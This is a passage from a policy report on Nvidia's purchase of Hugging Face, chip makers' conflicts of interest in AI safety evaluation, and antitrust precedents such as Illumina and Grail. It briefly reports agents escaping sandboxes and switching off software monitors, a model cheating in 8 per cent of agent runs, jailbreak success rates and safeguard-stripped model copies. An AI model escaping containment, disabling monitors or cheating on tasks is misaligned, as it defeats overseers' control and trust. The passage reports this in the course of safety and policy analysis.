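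Ranking models in search results is a less visible form of control. Nobody can browse 3 million models, so users rely on search and on lists of popular models. If Nvidia moved its Nemotron models up a few places, outsiders would have trouble noticing because the order changes all the time. A low ranking can also hide a safer model, or someone else's repaired version of a faulty one.

From 2023 to 2025, Hugging Face also ranked thousands of open models by putting them through the same tests for its Open LLM Leaderboard. In 2024 it replaced those tests with harder ones, partly because some models seemed to have been trained on the questions. The change was reasonable, but it also altered the order of the models, so even a well-run leaderboard gives its owner influence. Nvidia could one day display a Model Risk Bench score on every model's page, though it hasn't announced a plan to do so. This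 would help users who now see no safety results, but it would also make Nvidia's choice of risks the standard one.

The site's owner also learns who uses which models. Some totals are public. Chinese models had 41 per cent of downloads over a year and American ones 36.5 per cent, according to the newsletter article *tech extra the model you downloaded*. More detailed records could show Nvidia which companies were trying a competitor's model, and perhaps which models developers had uploaded privately before a launch. The same records would be valuable for safety, because the host could use them to warn anyone who had downloaded a faulty model.

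### What Nvidia has promised, and what it has left out

Jensen Huang promised in the announcement that Hugging Face would stay open to "every model builder" and that users would choose their own models, cloud services and chips. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) lists four promises: the site will remain open to the whole industry, anyone can upload and download the models they choose, other companies' chips will still work with it, and nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing. Nvidia also made the first three in a regulatory filing, but the fourth comes only from Huang.

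A promise by one executive depends on that executive staying in the job. Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 and, as NPR reported, returned less than two weeks later. A successor could have dropped the fourth promise more easily than the other three. The filing is stronger because misleading investors can be illegal, but it doesn't by itself give AMD or a model developer the right to enforce anything.

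In August, before Nvidia confirmed the deal, TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* reported growing concern about the site's neutrality. Inside the Suits proposes to check, a year after completion, whether a model built for AMD or Intel chips can still use the site "on equal footing". Equal footing is more than Nvidia has promised. Hugging Face could support AMD's chips but still add new features for them months after Nvidia's chips get them. None of the four promises covers search results, leaderboards, access to usage data, or who decides whether a model is too dangerous to host.

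Neutrality can also conflict with safety. A host has to refuse or remove dangerous models to protect people from them, but freedom to remove any model gives it a lot of power over its owner's competitors. Hugging Face faced this choice before the deal, when several competing chip makers owned shares in it but none owned the whole company. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to be fair, because developers can publish their models elsewhere. If many left, Nvidia would have spent nearly $13 billion on a much less useful site.

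### The Open Secure AI Alliance and the agent safety platform

Nvidia is also helping to shape what companies regard as good safety practice. In July 2026 it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. *Nvidia pushes ahead with security alliance for AI openness* (Saran, 2026) describes the alliance as a cross-industry group promoting open and secure AI to improve cyber defences. Microsoft, IBM and Dell joined, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not, according to *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026).

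NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes a Microsoft system in which several AI agents look for a software flaw, debate whether it is real, and then prove that an attacker could exploit it. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat distribute digitally signed fixes for open-source software. Another member, SpaceXAI, plans to publish the weights of its Grok models, so the alliance's work covers releasing models as well as defending them.

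In the same post, Nvidia asks policymakers to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warns against "blanket restrictions" on open frontier systems. Opposing a blanket restriction is reasonable, since some open models are clearly useful for defence. But a safety evaluation ought to determine whether a particular model helps defenders more than attackers, and Nvidia is asking governments to assume that open models in general do. OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial interests too, because they mainly sell access to closed models and would gain from limits on open ones.

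In September, Nvidia followed with a safety platform for AI agents. Hale (2026), in *Nvidia launches new AI safety program*, says the platform aims to stop models from escaping their sandboxes. Daws (2026), in *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform*, reports that it combines sandboxing with hardware monitoring. Hardware monitoring can add protection because an agent that escapes its sandbox may be able to switch off a software monitor, but would find it harder to tamper with a separate hardware monitor.

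This work is useful because several developers had recently disclosed incidents that better containment might have prevented. It also suits Nvidia commercially. ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026) notes that the launch came after some leading AI companies had called for a slowdown in AI development. A slowdown would probably reduce chip sales, whereas better containment lets companies keep buying chips and running agents. If the hardware monitoring works best on Nvidia's equipment, and customers or regulators come to expect it, safety would become a reason to buy from Nvidia.

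The platform can't replace a decision about whether to publish a model's weights, because attackers won't run a downloaded model in a sandbox.

A company can work with Nvidia on these projects without adopting Nvidia's views on regulation. Microsoft helped write the October guidance and belongs to the alliance, yet its December paper calls for independent outside assessment, with more scrutiny as the risk grows.

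### How outside evaluators could come to depend on Nvidia

Scale AI is the clearest documented example of an evaluator with ties to Nvidia. Besides writing tests for Model Risk Bench and training Nvidia's models, it invites Nemotron's users to buy the same training, so it would lose business if it damaged its relationship with Nvidia.

Goodfire is one of the outside companies that assess OpenAI's models, and it is now developing a monitoring tool with Nvidia, OpenAI's supplier and shareholder. An unfavourable assessment of OpenAI could therefore hurt Nvidia. How serious this is depends on whether Nvidia pays Goodfire and how much of Goodfire's income that represents. Rules that require evaluators to disclose only their ties to the company under test or its competitors could miss this connection.

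Cisco has also tested open models itself. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) ran automated attacks on eight of them and found weaknesses in every one, using both single-message and multi-message attacks. The study came a year before Nvidia announced Cisco's contribution to Model Risk Bench. If Cisco repeated it with Nemotron, it would be testing a partner's product.

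Hugging Face's staff are due to move to Nvidia, which will give its researchers a tie to a chip maker. One of them, Avijit Ghosh, co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) with researchers from universities, the UK's AI Security Institute and several non-profits. After the move, the next paper of this kind may have an author whose employer sells chips and publishes open models. That paper should disclose the tie, but the tie would not be a reason to dismiss the research.

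Evaluators could depend on the chip maker much more widely for computing. An evaluator using chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would need at least 14 of them just to hold the 1,100 gigabytes of Nemotron 3 Ultra's 16-bit version. The four-bit version would fit on four, with little memory left to run it. Testing the smaller version is cheaper, but the results may not apply to the larger one, because compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without making it worse at its tasks, as Markovic reports. A thorough evaluator would need enough money to test both.

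Universities and non-profits often can't pay for the computing power that safety testing needs, so chip makers are an obvious source of help. In 2024, for example, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers access to computing power. Such gifts make more research possible, and the donor has less influence over individual projects when a public body distributes them. A grant directly from Nvidia to a group that tests Nemotron would be more of a problem, especially if it had to be renewed every year. Even if Nvidia never complained about the findings, the group might choose questions that were less awkward for the company.

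Early access to models could have a similar effect. Anyone can test an open model after its release, but only Nvidia can let outsiders test it beforehand, and the evaluators it invites will want to be invited again. Evaluators may also hope to work for Nvidia, which is recruiting safety staff and can offer shares in one of the world's most valuable companies.

The most indirect pressure on evaluators would come through other developers. Evaluators depend on companies such as Reflection AI for access to models and sometimes for payment, and those companies depend on Nvidia for chips while supplies are short. A developer might therefore avoid hiring an evaluator that had embarrassed Nvidia, even if Nvidia had never asked it to. This pressure, like that from grants, early access and job prospects, is a possibility to guard against, not an account of something that has happened. It would be very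 hard to document because developers rarely have to explain why they didn't choose a particular evaluator.

### Testing open models without permission

Open weights protect outside testing in ways that closed models can't. A researcher who downloads Nemotron doesn't need Nvidia's approval to test it, and Nvidia can't close the researcher's account or quietly change the model halfway through the experiment. Others can repeat the test on the same file. The researcher can also examine the model's activations, or train it on harmful examples to see what an attacker could make it do.

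Outsiders have used this freedom to evaluate Nvidia's models. Vals AI's *NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra evaluated across our benchmark suite* (2026) ranked Ultra fifth among open-weight models in overall ability. The ranking shows that Nvidia doesn't control how people rate its models, although it wasn't a safety test. The *EvoSafeHarness* study tested Ultra's safety as an agent, and its findings were unfavourable. Nvidia's ownership of Hugging Face wouldn't prevent such work, because researchers can share copies of a model through other sites if its licence allows.

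The UK AI Security Institute likewise says that open models allow widespread adversarial testing and reduce market concentration. But attackers get the same access as researchers and can use any dangerous abilities a model has.

Even when evaluators are free to test a model, they have limited time, and a model that few people have heard of may get no safety testing at all. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. It also warns that a model's dangers may become clear only after a serious misuse.

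Outside tests of a published model can change how people use it, or lead its developer to be more careful with the next one, but they come too late to stop the release.

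## How have companies that already own both chips and models handled safety decisions?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design AI chips, and each also builds AI models or owns part of a company that does. None of them sells chips as widely as Nvidia, so their record is only a rough guide to how Nvidia might behave. The safety arrangements that Google agreed to when it bought the AI company DeepMind had little effect, and in 2025 Google published safety information about a major model weeks late. But developers with no chip business have done similar things, and no public evidence links any of these decisions to chip sales.

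### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As conditions of the sale, DeepMind's founders, including Demis Hassabis, got Google to agree to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology and not to use it for military purposes. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in the magazine *1843* that a signed agreement gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence (a system with roughly human ability across most tasks) that DeepMind built. On paper, this was a strong safeguard because it took the most important decision away from Google's ordinary management.

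Google never named the board's members or published a decision by them, so outsiders can't tell whether the board ever constrained anything.

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had considered a form that non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, told staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work instead.

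By 2021 DeepMind had little bargaining power. It had lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent group had waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. Although the founders could have refused to sell in 2014, by 2021 they couldn't easily leave and take the staff, computers and research with them. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind, which it assigned to build Gemini, its main family of models.

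The military condition did not last either. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Government demand and the fear of losing contracts to competitors explain the change at all four companies better than ownership does, although Google's decision could look like a parent company overriding the safety commitments of a business it bought.

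Chips played no obvious part in what happened to DeepMind's ethics board. Google put its first AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, into service in 2015, the year after it bought DeepMind. The case is better evidence about promises made at the time of a purchase than about chip ownership. The board depended on Google's cooperation, and nobody outside the company had the information or authority to insist on it.

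### Late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a model card or any other safety report for it. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documents when the model became generally available. But anyone with a free account could already use the model by the end of March.

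Google published a short model card in mid-April and a longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in June. According to the report, the new models kept "robust" safety scores while becoming much more helpful than earlier ones.

The dispute continued into August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google told *Time* magazine that it was fulfilling them. It also confirmed that it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after releasing it to the public.

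Google may still have finished its own tests before the launch and only been slow to write them up. But for several weeks the public could not check the results, and Google had a commercial reason not to wait for the report, because it was competing with OpenAI for users.

OpenAI, which did not sell chips, did much the same that year. In February 2025 it launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing the safety document for it. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a safety document, saying the model was not at the frontier. Competition to launch first is enough to explain the late documents at both companies.

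### Google's current rules and Gemini 4

Google's rules are more specific than Nvidia's about which abilities are too dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* uses "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set them, staff identify the main ways a model could cause such harm, and then the minimum abilities it would need. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* applies this method to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, which is not on Nvidia's list of frontier dangers.

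Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to get some warning before a model becomes dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026, reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to an archived copy of ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework took effect on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) explains, in a post it later updated, that this version adds "tracked capability levels" in some areas, which require staff to assess and reduce a risk once it becomes significant, even if the model has not reached the critical level. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that Google also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Google, which owns both chips and models,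 therefore made some of its rules stricter as its models became more valuable.

The people who apply the rules still work for Google. The February 2025 version of the framework assigned the review of safety plans to internal councils, and no outsider had a vote. In that respect Google is like OpenAI and Nvidia.

Google released the Gemini 4 models after the 3.1 rules took effect, and outsiders have tested at least one of them, Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results from November 2026 for Neon and for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On requests about chemical weapons, a single attempt to get past the model's safeguards succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time for Neon and 1.4 per cent for Astra. Neon's rate for biological weapons was 6.2 per cent. In a separate test of agents doing ordinary tasks, Neon cheated in 8 per cent of runs.

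The chip owner's model did about four times worse on the chemical test. But Gray Swan compared one model from each company, and the developers may have made different choices about how many harmless requests to refuse. Gray Swan also does paid work for developers, although it keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder to train a model to pass.

Google keeps Gemini's weights on its own servers, so it can strengthen the safeguards after a poor evaluation result. It publishes weights only for Gemma, a separate and less capable model family. Owning chips therefore does not always lead a company to publish its best model's weights.

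### Amazon's reports on its Nova models

Amazon designs AI chips called Trainium, which customers mostly rent through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It also builds models. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in its most capable models and credits METR with feedback on the draft. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon must add safeguards or pause. The team that develops the model applies the safeguards, so, as at Nvidia, the people who want to release a model also do much of the work of making it acceptable.

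The framework covers three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Amazon's most capable model of the time for all three and concludes that it was safe to release. The report came out in July, more than two months after the model went on sale.

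Amazon published its next report more quickly. Nova 2.0 Lite went on sale in December 2025, and Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) published *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* in January. They used outside reviewers and promised similar reports for later Nova models. Both reports list only Amazon employees as authors, so they are a developer's account of its own product with some outside help. Even so, Amazon has published a dedicated report on dangerous abilities for each of these models, which is more than Nvidia's model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning offers.

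### The release of Ergo

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, its first large open-weight model, for writing software and running agents. Amazon's launch post (2026) compares Ergo with other models on twelve benchmarks in coding, science, machine learning and office work. On a coding test that Amazon wrote and ran, Ergo completed 65.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 58.6 per cent for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 4.1 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Amazon's role in the test can't explain so large a gap with Nemotron, so Ergo is a more important release than any model Nvidia has published so far.

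None of the twelve benchmarks tests safety, but one, FrontierML, measures machine learning ability, which is relevant to Amazon's concern about automated AI research. Ergo scored 24.5 on it, well below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at 53.5 and slightly below Kimi K3.1 Pro at 29.6. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was already available to download, which is a fair argument that publishing Ergo added little danger from automated AI research.

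The timing of safety reports matters more for Ergo than it did for Nova. If the January report on Nova 2.0 Lite had revealed a serious problem, Amazon could have withdrawn the model, but it can't withdraw Ergo. The promise in that report applied to Nova models, but Ergo has a different name and comes from a newer group, Amazon Frontier Model Research.

Amazon relies partly on Ergo's licence to prevent misuse. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Amazon Ergo* that the licence forbids users to deliberately bypass the model's safeguards. One day after release, versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face. Amazon could take action against a company that used one, but the rule offers little protection against an anonymous attacker. Amazon also states that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that European law treats as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants.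 A business that builds such a product does so at its own risk, so Amazon bears less of the cost if something goes wrong.

Amazon's reasons for giving Ergo away resemble Nvidia's. Fried (2026) points out in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* that Amazon can give away the model and still earn money from running it, and that developing models and chips together makes AWS an attractive place to run it. The licence protects some of this income. A company that wants to offer Ergo to others as an online service needs a separate contract if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million a year, whether or not the revenue comes from AI. Most large cloud companies that compete with AWS would exceed that limit.

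But downloads don't help Amazon's chip business the way they help Nvidia's. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), and the model produces more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3. A company that runs Ergo on its own premises will probably use Nvidia hardware. Cornelißen cites instructions that call for at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight of its B200s. The smallest official version also uses the open number format MXFP4 rather than a format Amazon owns.

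Amazon's interest in Trainium therefore gives it a reason to keep a model online, where Amazon can also fix faults. It published the weights anyway. Winning customers was probably the stronger motive, since Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, told Fried that businesses wanted a capable open model from a trusted American company.

One executive, Peter DeSantis, oversees both Amazon's foundation models and its chips as senior vice president for models, custom silicon and quantum computing (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). If a safety test delayed a model that Amazon had planned to launch alongside a new chip, the delay would affect both parts of his job. His title doesn't show how Amazon rewards him or whether he has the final say on releases.

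Amazon says publicly that companies should release models only when they are safe and fully tested. Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026), a Reuters story from September, notes that Amazon stopped short of calling for the industry to slow down. Moore's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026) reports that in November Matt Garman, who runs AWS, argued that safety can't depend on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in using AI. Garman has a point, because a brake doesn't help if nobody notices the danger in time. A week after his remarks, Amazon released a model that it has no way to stop.

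### What Amazon's stake in Anthropic lets it decide

Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. The shares it receives are non-voting, according to its securities filings, and it has no seat on Anthropic's board. Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic, also without votes or a board seat, according to court documents reported by the *New York Times* in 2025.

Under these terms, neither Amazon nor Google can approve or block a release. Anthropic also has an unusual safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Investors with votes would have found the Trust easier to outvote than to ignore, but Amazon and Google have no votes and can do neither.

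Amazon and Google influence Anthropic mainly as suppliers. Anthropic trains models on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and it sells Claude through both companies' cloud services. If either company withdrew its chips, Anthropic would struggle to replace them quickly. But because Anthropic also uses Nvidia chips, no single supplier can easily threaten it.

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos is the most useful evidence about these ties, because its investors would have earned more from a general release. Amazon and Google, two chip designers among its largest investors, would have gained both as shareholders and as chip suppliers, yet Anthropic was able to withhold a valuable product. The test is imperfect, because the model was expensive to run and Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to offer it to everyone.

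Anthropic allowed a group of organisations to use Mythos early, including its investors Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. There were good security reasons to choose them, since their software runs much of the internet. But an investor that competes with other cloud companies or developers can benefit from seeing a model months before those rivals do, even if it has no say over the release.

Amazon and Anthropic also disagree in public. Anthropic's leaders had voiced support for slowing AI development by September, when Amazon declined to do the same. Owning part of Anthropic has evidently not let Amazon control what Anthropic says about safety, or led Amazon to adopt Anthropic's views.

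### Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and owned about 27 per cent of it after a reorganisation in October 2025. Unlike the others, these two companies shared the power to approve releases. Their Deployment Safety Board, which had members from both companies, had to approve any model above a certain level of capability before either company deployed it.

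In late 2022, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, according to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025). OpenAI's own directors were not told, and Hagey writes that they found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had given a similar account to the *New York Times* in June 2024. He said users had reported strange behaviour from the version of Microsoft's Bing search engine being tested, and that the safety board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it learned of the tests. A Microsoft spokesman initially denied that the tests had used GPT-4.

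OpenAI did not always follow the procedure closely either. Hagey reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents, she found that the joint board had approved only one.

The joint board could review only what the companies submitted to it. It could not stop a Microsoft team that already had the model on its own servers from going ahead, and there is no sign that Microsoft faced a penalty. A shared board might work better if the developer kept the weights until the board had voted, because a partner that had promised to wait for approval would then also be technically unable to use the model without it.

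Chip profits can't explain what happened, since Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, nine months before it announced its first AI chip, Maia. Microsoft had another strong motive, because a better Bing offered a rare chance to win customers from Google's search engine. Chip sales are only one of many possible reasons for a company to want to release a model early.

OpenAI reviews its models internally under its 2025 framework. This removes one source of confusion, but a partner that might object no longer has a formal role in the process.

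### How chip owners compare with other developers

The most recent broad comparison is the July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. A panel of outside experts assigns grades in six areas, including how developers test for risk, how they govern themselves and what they disclose.

eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading scores. Anthropic came first of nine companies with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, both a C. Anthropic led in five of the six areas and OpenAI in the other, risk assessment, where the Future of Life Institute credits it with a wider set of tests and more work with outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed, and Mistral came last.

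Google, the clearest case of a company owning both chips and a leading developer, did slightly worse than the two best developers and much better than the worst. DeepSeek and Mistral sell no chips, so lacking a chip business doesn't guarantee good practice. The differences among developers without chip businesses are far larger than the gap between Google and OpenAI.

Companies that own both chips and models are also hard to separate from those that don't. Meta, which came fourth, designs chips for its own data centres, and OpenAI has been developing a chip with Broadcom. Anthropic sells no chips, but chip makers own part of it. Alibaba, which the institute rated in 2025, has a chip subsidiary and a family of open models.

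*AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) lists the eight companies in the previous edition, which did not include Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia. The 2026 edition appears to have added only Mistral, which leaves out most of the companies for which the question matters. In the 2025 ratings by Stelling and colleagues, which did cover Nvidia, neither the highest-scoring nor the lowest-scoring company had a chip business.

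As eWEEK notes, the index's scores don't certify how safely a particular model behaves.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. If chip ownership were the main cause, Google should have stood out from the other companies, but it did not.

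### Why these companies are only a rough guide to Nvidia

Google and Amazon designed their chips mainly to run their own services and to rent out through their own clouds. A free answer from Gemini uses chip time that Google could have rented out, whereas other people buy or rent the chips to run Nvidia's free Nemotron models. Under the release rule described earlier, the chip profit from a free model is small or negative for Google while chips are scarce, but it could be large for Nvidia. Because of this difference, a clean safety record at Google would not show that the chip-profit motive is harmless at Nvidia.

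The difference is shrinking because Google and Amazon are supplying chips to more outside customers, so they will gain more from any growth in the use of AI, whoever builds the model. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and Amazon plans to run other companies' models on its newest chips.

DeepMind's release decisions also can't be usefully compared before and after Google bought it, because it was a research company with almost nothing on the market at the time. Google, Amazon and Microsoft differ from Anthropic and OpenAI in age, size, other products and exposure to lawsuits, as well as in chip ownership. With three companies and that many differences, even a large gap in safety practice would be hard to attribute to any one cause.

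AMD is the closest match, because it sells chips on the open market and bought Silo AI outright in 2024. But the models it has released since are small or build on other companies' work. Instella, a language model AMD trained from scratch and released in 2025, has 3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra. AMD has not yet had to decide whether to hold back a model that could do serious harm.

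## What happened when dominant suppliers elsewhere in technology bought firms that depended on them?

Regulators have dealt with similar conflicts before. Four cases are well documented, three of which involved a completed or attempted purchase. Illumina, the main maker of gene sequencers, bought a developer of cancer tests in 2021 and divested it in 2024. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022. Microsoft bought the code-sharing site GitHub in 2018 and has kept it broadly open to competitors, but in 2025 it decided that GitHub would no longer have its own chief executive. The fourth case is Openreach, which began as the network division of BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly. BT still owns the company, under commitments that the regulator monitors.

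Illumina's case is the closest to a model developer's dependence on Nvidia, because the test developer could not work without Illumina's machines. In the other three, the worry was mainly about other companies that relied on Arm, GitHub or Openreach. In all four disputes, regulators asked whether an owner would treat its rivals unfairly, but not whether it would become less careful about dangers to the public.

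### How a supplier can gain by driving customers away

Foreclosure means that a supplier denies or worsens its rivals' access to something they need. US courts ask whether the merged company would have the ability and the incentive to do this. A supplier with no competitors clearly has the ability. The incentive is harder to establish, because a supplier that drives away a customer loses the sale. It gains overall only if enough of that customer's buyers move to the business the supplier has bought.

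In a hypothetical example, a sequencer maker earns $100 in profit from the sequencing for each cancer test, whoever sells the test, and the seller earns another $300. The sequencer maker owns part of one test developer and is considering whether to hinder the others.

| Share of the developer it owns | Profit on a rival's test | Profit on the developer's test | Share of lost buyers who must switch |
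|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $100 | $136 | 74% |
| 100% | $100 | $400 | 25% |

If the company holds a 12 per cent stake in the developer, foreclosing a rival is profitable only if about three-quarters of the rival's lost buyers choose the developer's test instead, but with full ownership a quarter is enough. Buying the developer has therefore given the company a much stronger reason to mistreat the developer's rivals, even though it sells the same machines as before.

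Economists have found both benefits and harms from this kind of ownership. *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms* (Fernando Luco and Guillermo Marshall, 2020) examines Coca-Cola and PepsiCo's purchases of bottling companies that also bottled Dr Pepper drinks. The buyers' own drinks became cheaper, but the Dr Pepper drinks from the same bottlers became more expensive. *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (Gregory Crawford and colleagues, 2018) examines American cable companies that owned regional sports channels. It found that viewers gained on average where rules made the owners sell the channels to competitors. In Philadelphia, where a gap in the rules allowed it, Comcast kept its sports channel from satellite companies for years. Companies do sometimes act as the theory predicts, but a purchase can also benefit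 customers, and much depends on whether somebody enforces competitors' access.

### Illumina and Grail

Illumina founded Grail in 2015 to develop a blood test that could detect many kinds of cancer at once. In 2017 Illumina brought in outside investors to pay for clinical trials, which reduced its stake to 12 per cent, and in September 2020 it agreed to buy the company back for $8 billion. By then several other companies were developing similar tests. According to the US appeals court opinion in *Illumina v. FTC* (Clement, 2023), all of them needed Illumina's sequencers and had no alternative.

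The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, feared that Illumina would help Grail beat other developers. The FTC said Illumina could raise those developers' costs or give them worse supplies, service or access to new technology. It also pointed out that Illumina had given Grail special prices when Illumina owned all of Grail.

Illumina responded with a standard supply contract called the Open Offer, which it made available in March 2021 to every American company that sold cancer tests for profit. Customers could accept the offer until August 2027, Illumina could not withdraw it, and the contract would last until August 2033. It promised customers the same prices and the same access to products and services as Grail. Customers could sue Illumina for breaking the contract, which made it a far more serious commitment than a press release.

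The FTC's administrative judge thought the contract was good enough and ruled for Illumina in September 2022. The agency's commissioners then overruled the judge and ordered Illumina to sell Grail. They thought such a contract would have to anticipate every way Illumina could harm Grail's competitors, and that this one didn't, according to *Fifth Circuit Accepts Vertical Harm Theory*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

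Illumina appealed. Its best argument was that it earned nearly 90 per cent of its revenue from sequencing and would be foolish to anger the customers who provided it. Clement doubted this because Illumina could hurt competitors without other customers noticing, for example by delivering late or slightly reducing technical support, and customers who did notice would have nowhere else to go. Illumina also planned to become mainly a testing company, and it projected that its testing profits would be nearly eight times its sequencing profits by 2035. The court therefore upheld the finding that, leaving aside the Open Offer, the purchase was likely to harm competition. It gave little weight to the old special prices because the market had changed so much since Illumina first owned Grail.

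The court nevertheless cancelled the FTC's order in December 2023 because the commissioners had required Illumina to show that the Open Offer would remove all the harm to competition. The law forbids only mergers that reduce competition substantially, so the court told the FTC to reassess the contract under that standard.

Illumina decided within days of the court's ruling to give up Grail. Truth on the Market's *FTC v. Illumina/Grail* (2024), a commentary critical of the FTC, called the outcome a loss for consumers and argued that the court's objection concerned the central part of Illumina's defence. The Open Markets Institute, which had supported the FTC in court, took the opposite view in *Illumina's Plan to Sell Off Grail*. It said that a dominant company should not be allowed to buy a business when it controls something that business and its rivals all need.

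The European case ended just as inconclusively. The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation in July 2021, and Illumina completed its purchase of Grail the following month without waiting for the result. The Commission ordered Illumina to keep Grail separate, then prohibited the deal in September 2022, as the National Law Review reports. Illumina spun Grail off in June 2024, keeping 14.5 per cent of the shares. Less than three months later, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had lacked authority to review the deal, because the national regulators that referred it could not have reviewed it themselves.

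Illumina had to run Grail as a separate company throughout, so nobody found out how Illumina would have treated the other developers or whether the Open Offer would have protected them. The case does show that courts will accept the foreclosure theory when the supplier is a monopoly.

The comparison with chips works well for supply. Nvidia's customers have more choice than Grail's rivals had, since Google, Amazon and AMD also make AI chips, but during a shortage Nvidia could still disadvantage a developer by delivering late, which is hard to tell from an ordinary delay. The comparison works less well for the incentive, because Nvidia gives its models away and so would not earn the example's $300 by taking users from a developer that already uses its chips. It would gain much more by drawing users away from models that run on a competitor's chips, so AMD probably has more to fear from foreclosure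 than Mistral does.

Illumina also claimed that the purchase would benefit patients, for instance by getting Grail's test approved sooner. The court accepted the FTC's finding that Illumina had not shown how. A chip maker's claim that its money will let a developer test models more carefully deserves the same scepticism. The claim could well be true, but the chip maker has the budgets and staffing plans that would prove it.

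### Nvidia and Arm

Arm designs the basic technology of processors and licenses it to other companies, including Nvidia and many of its competitors. Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm from the Japanese investment company SoftBank for $40 billion. In December 2021 the FTC's commissioners voted 4–0 to sue.

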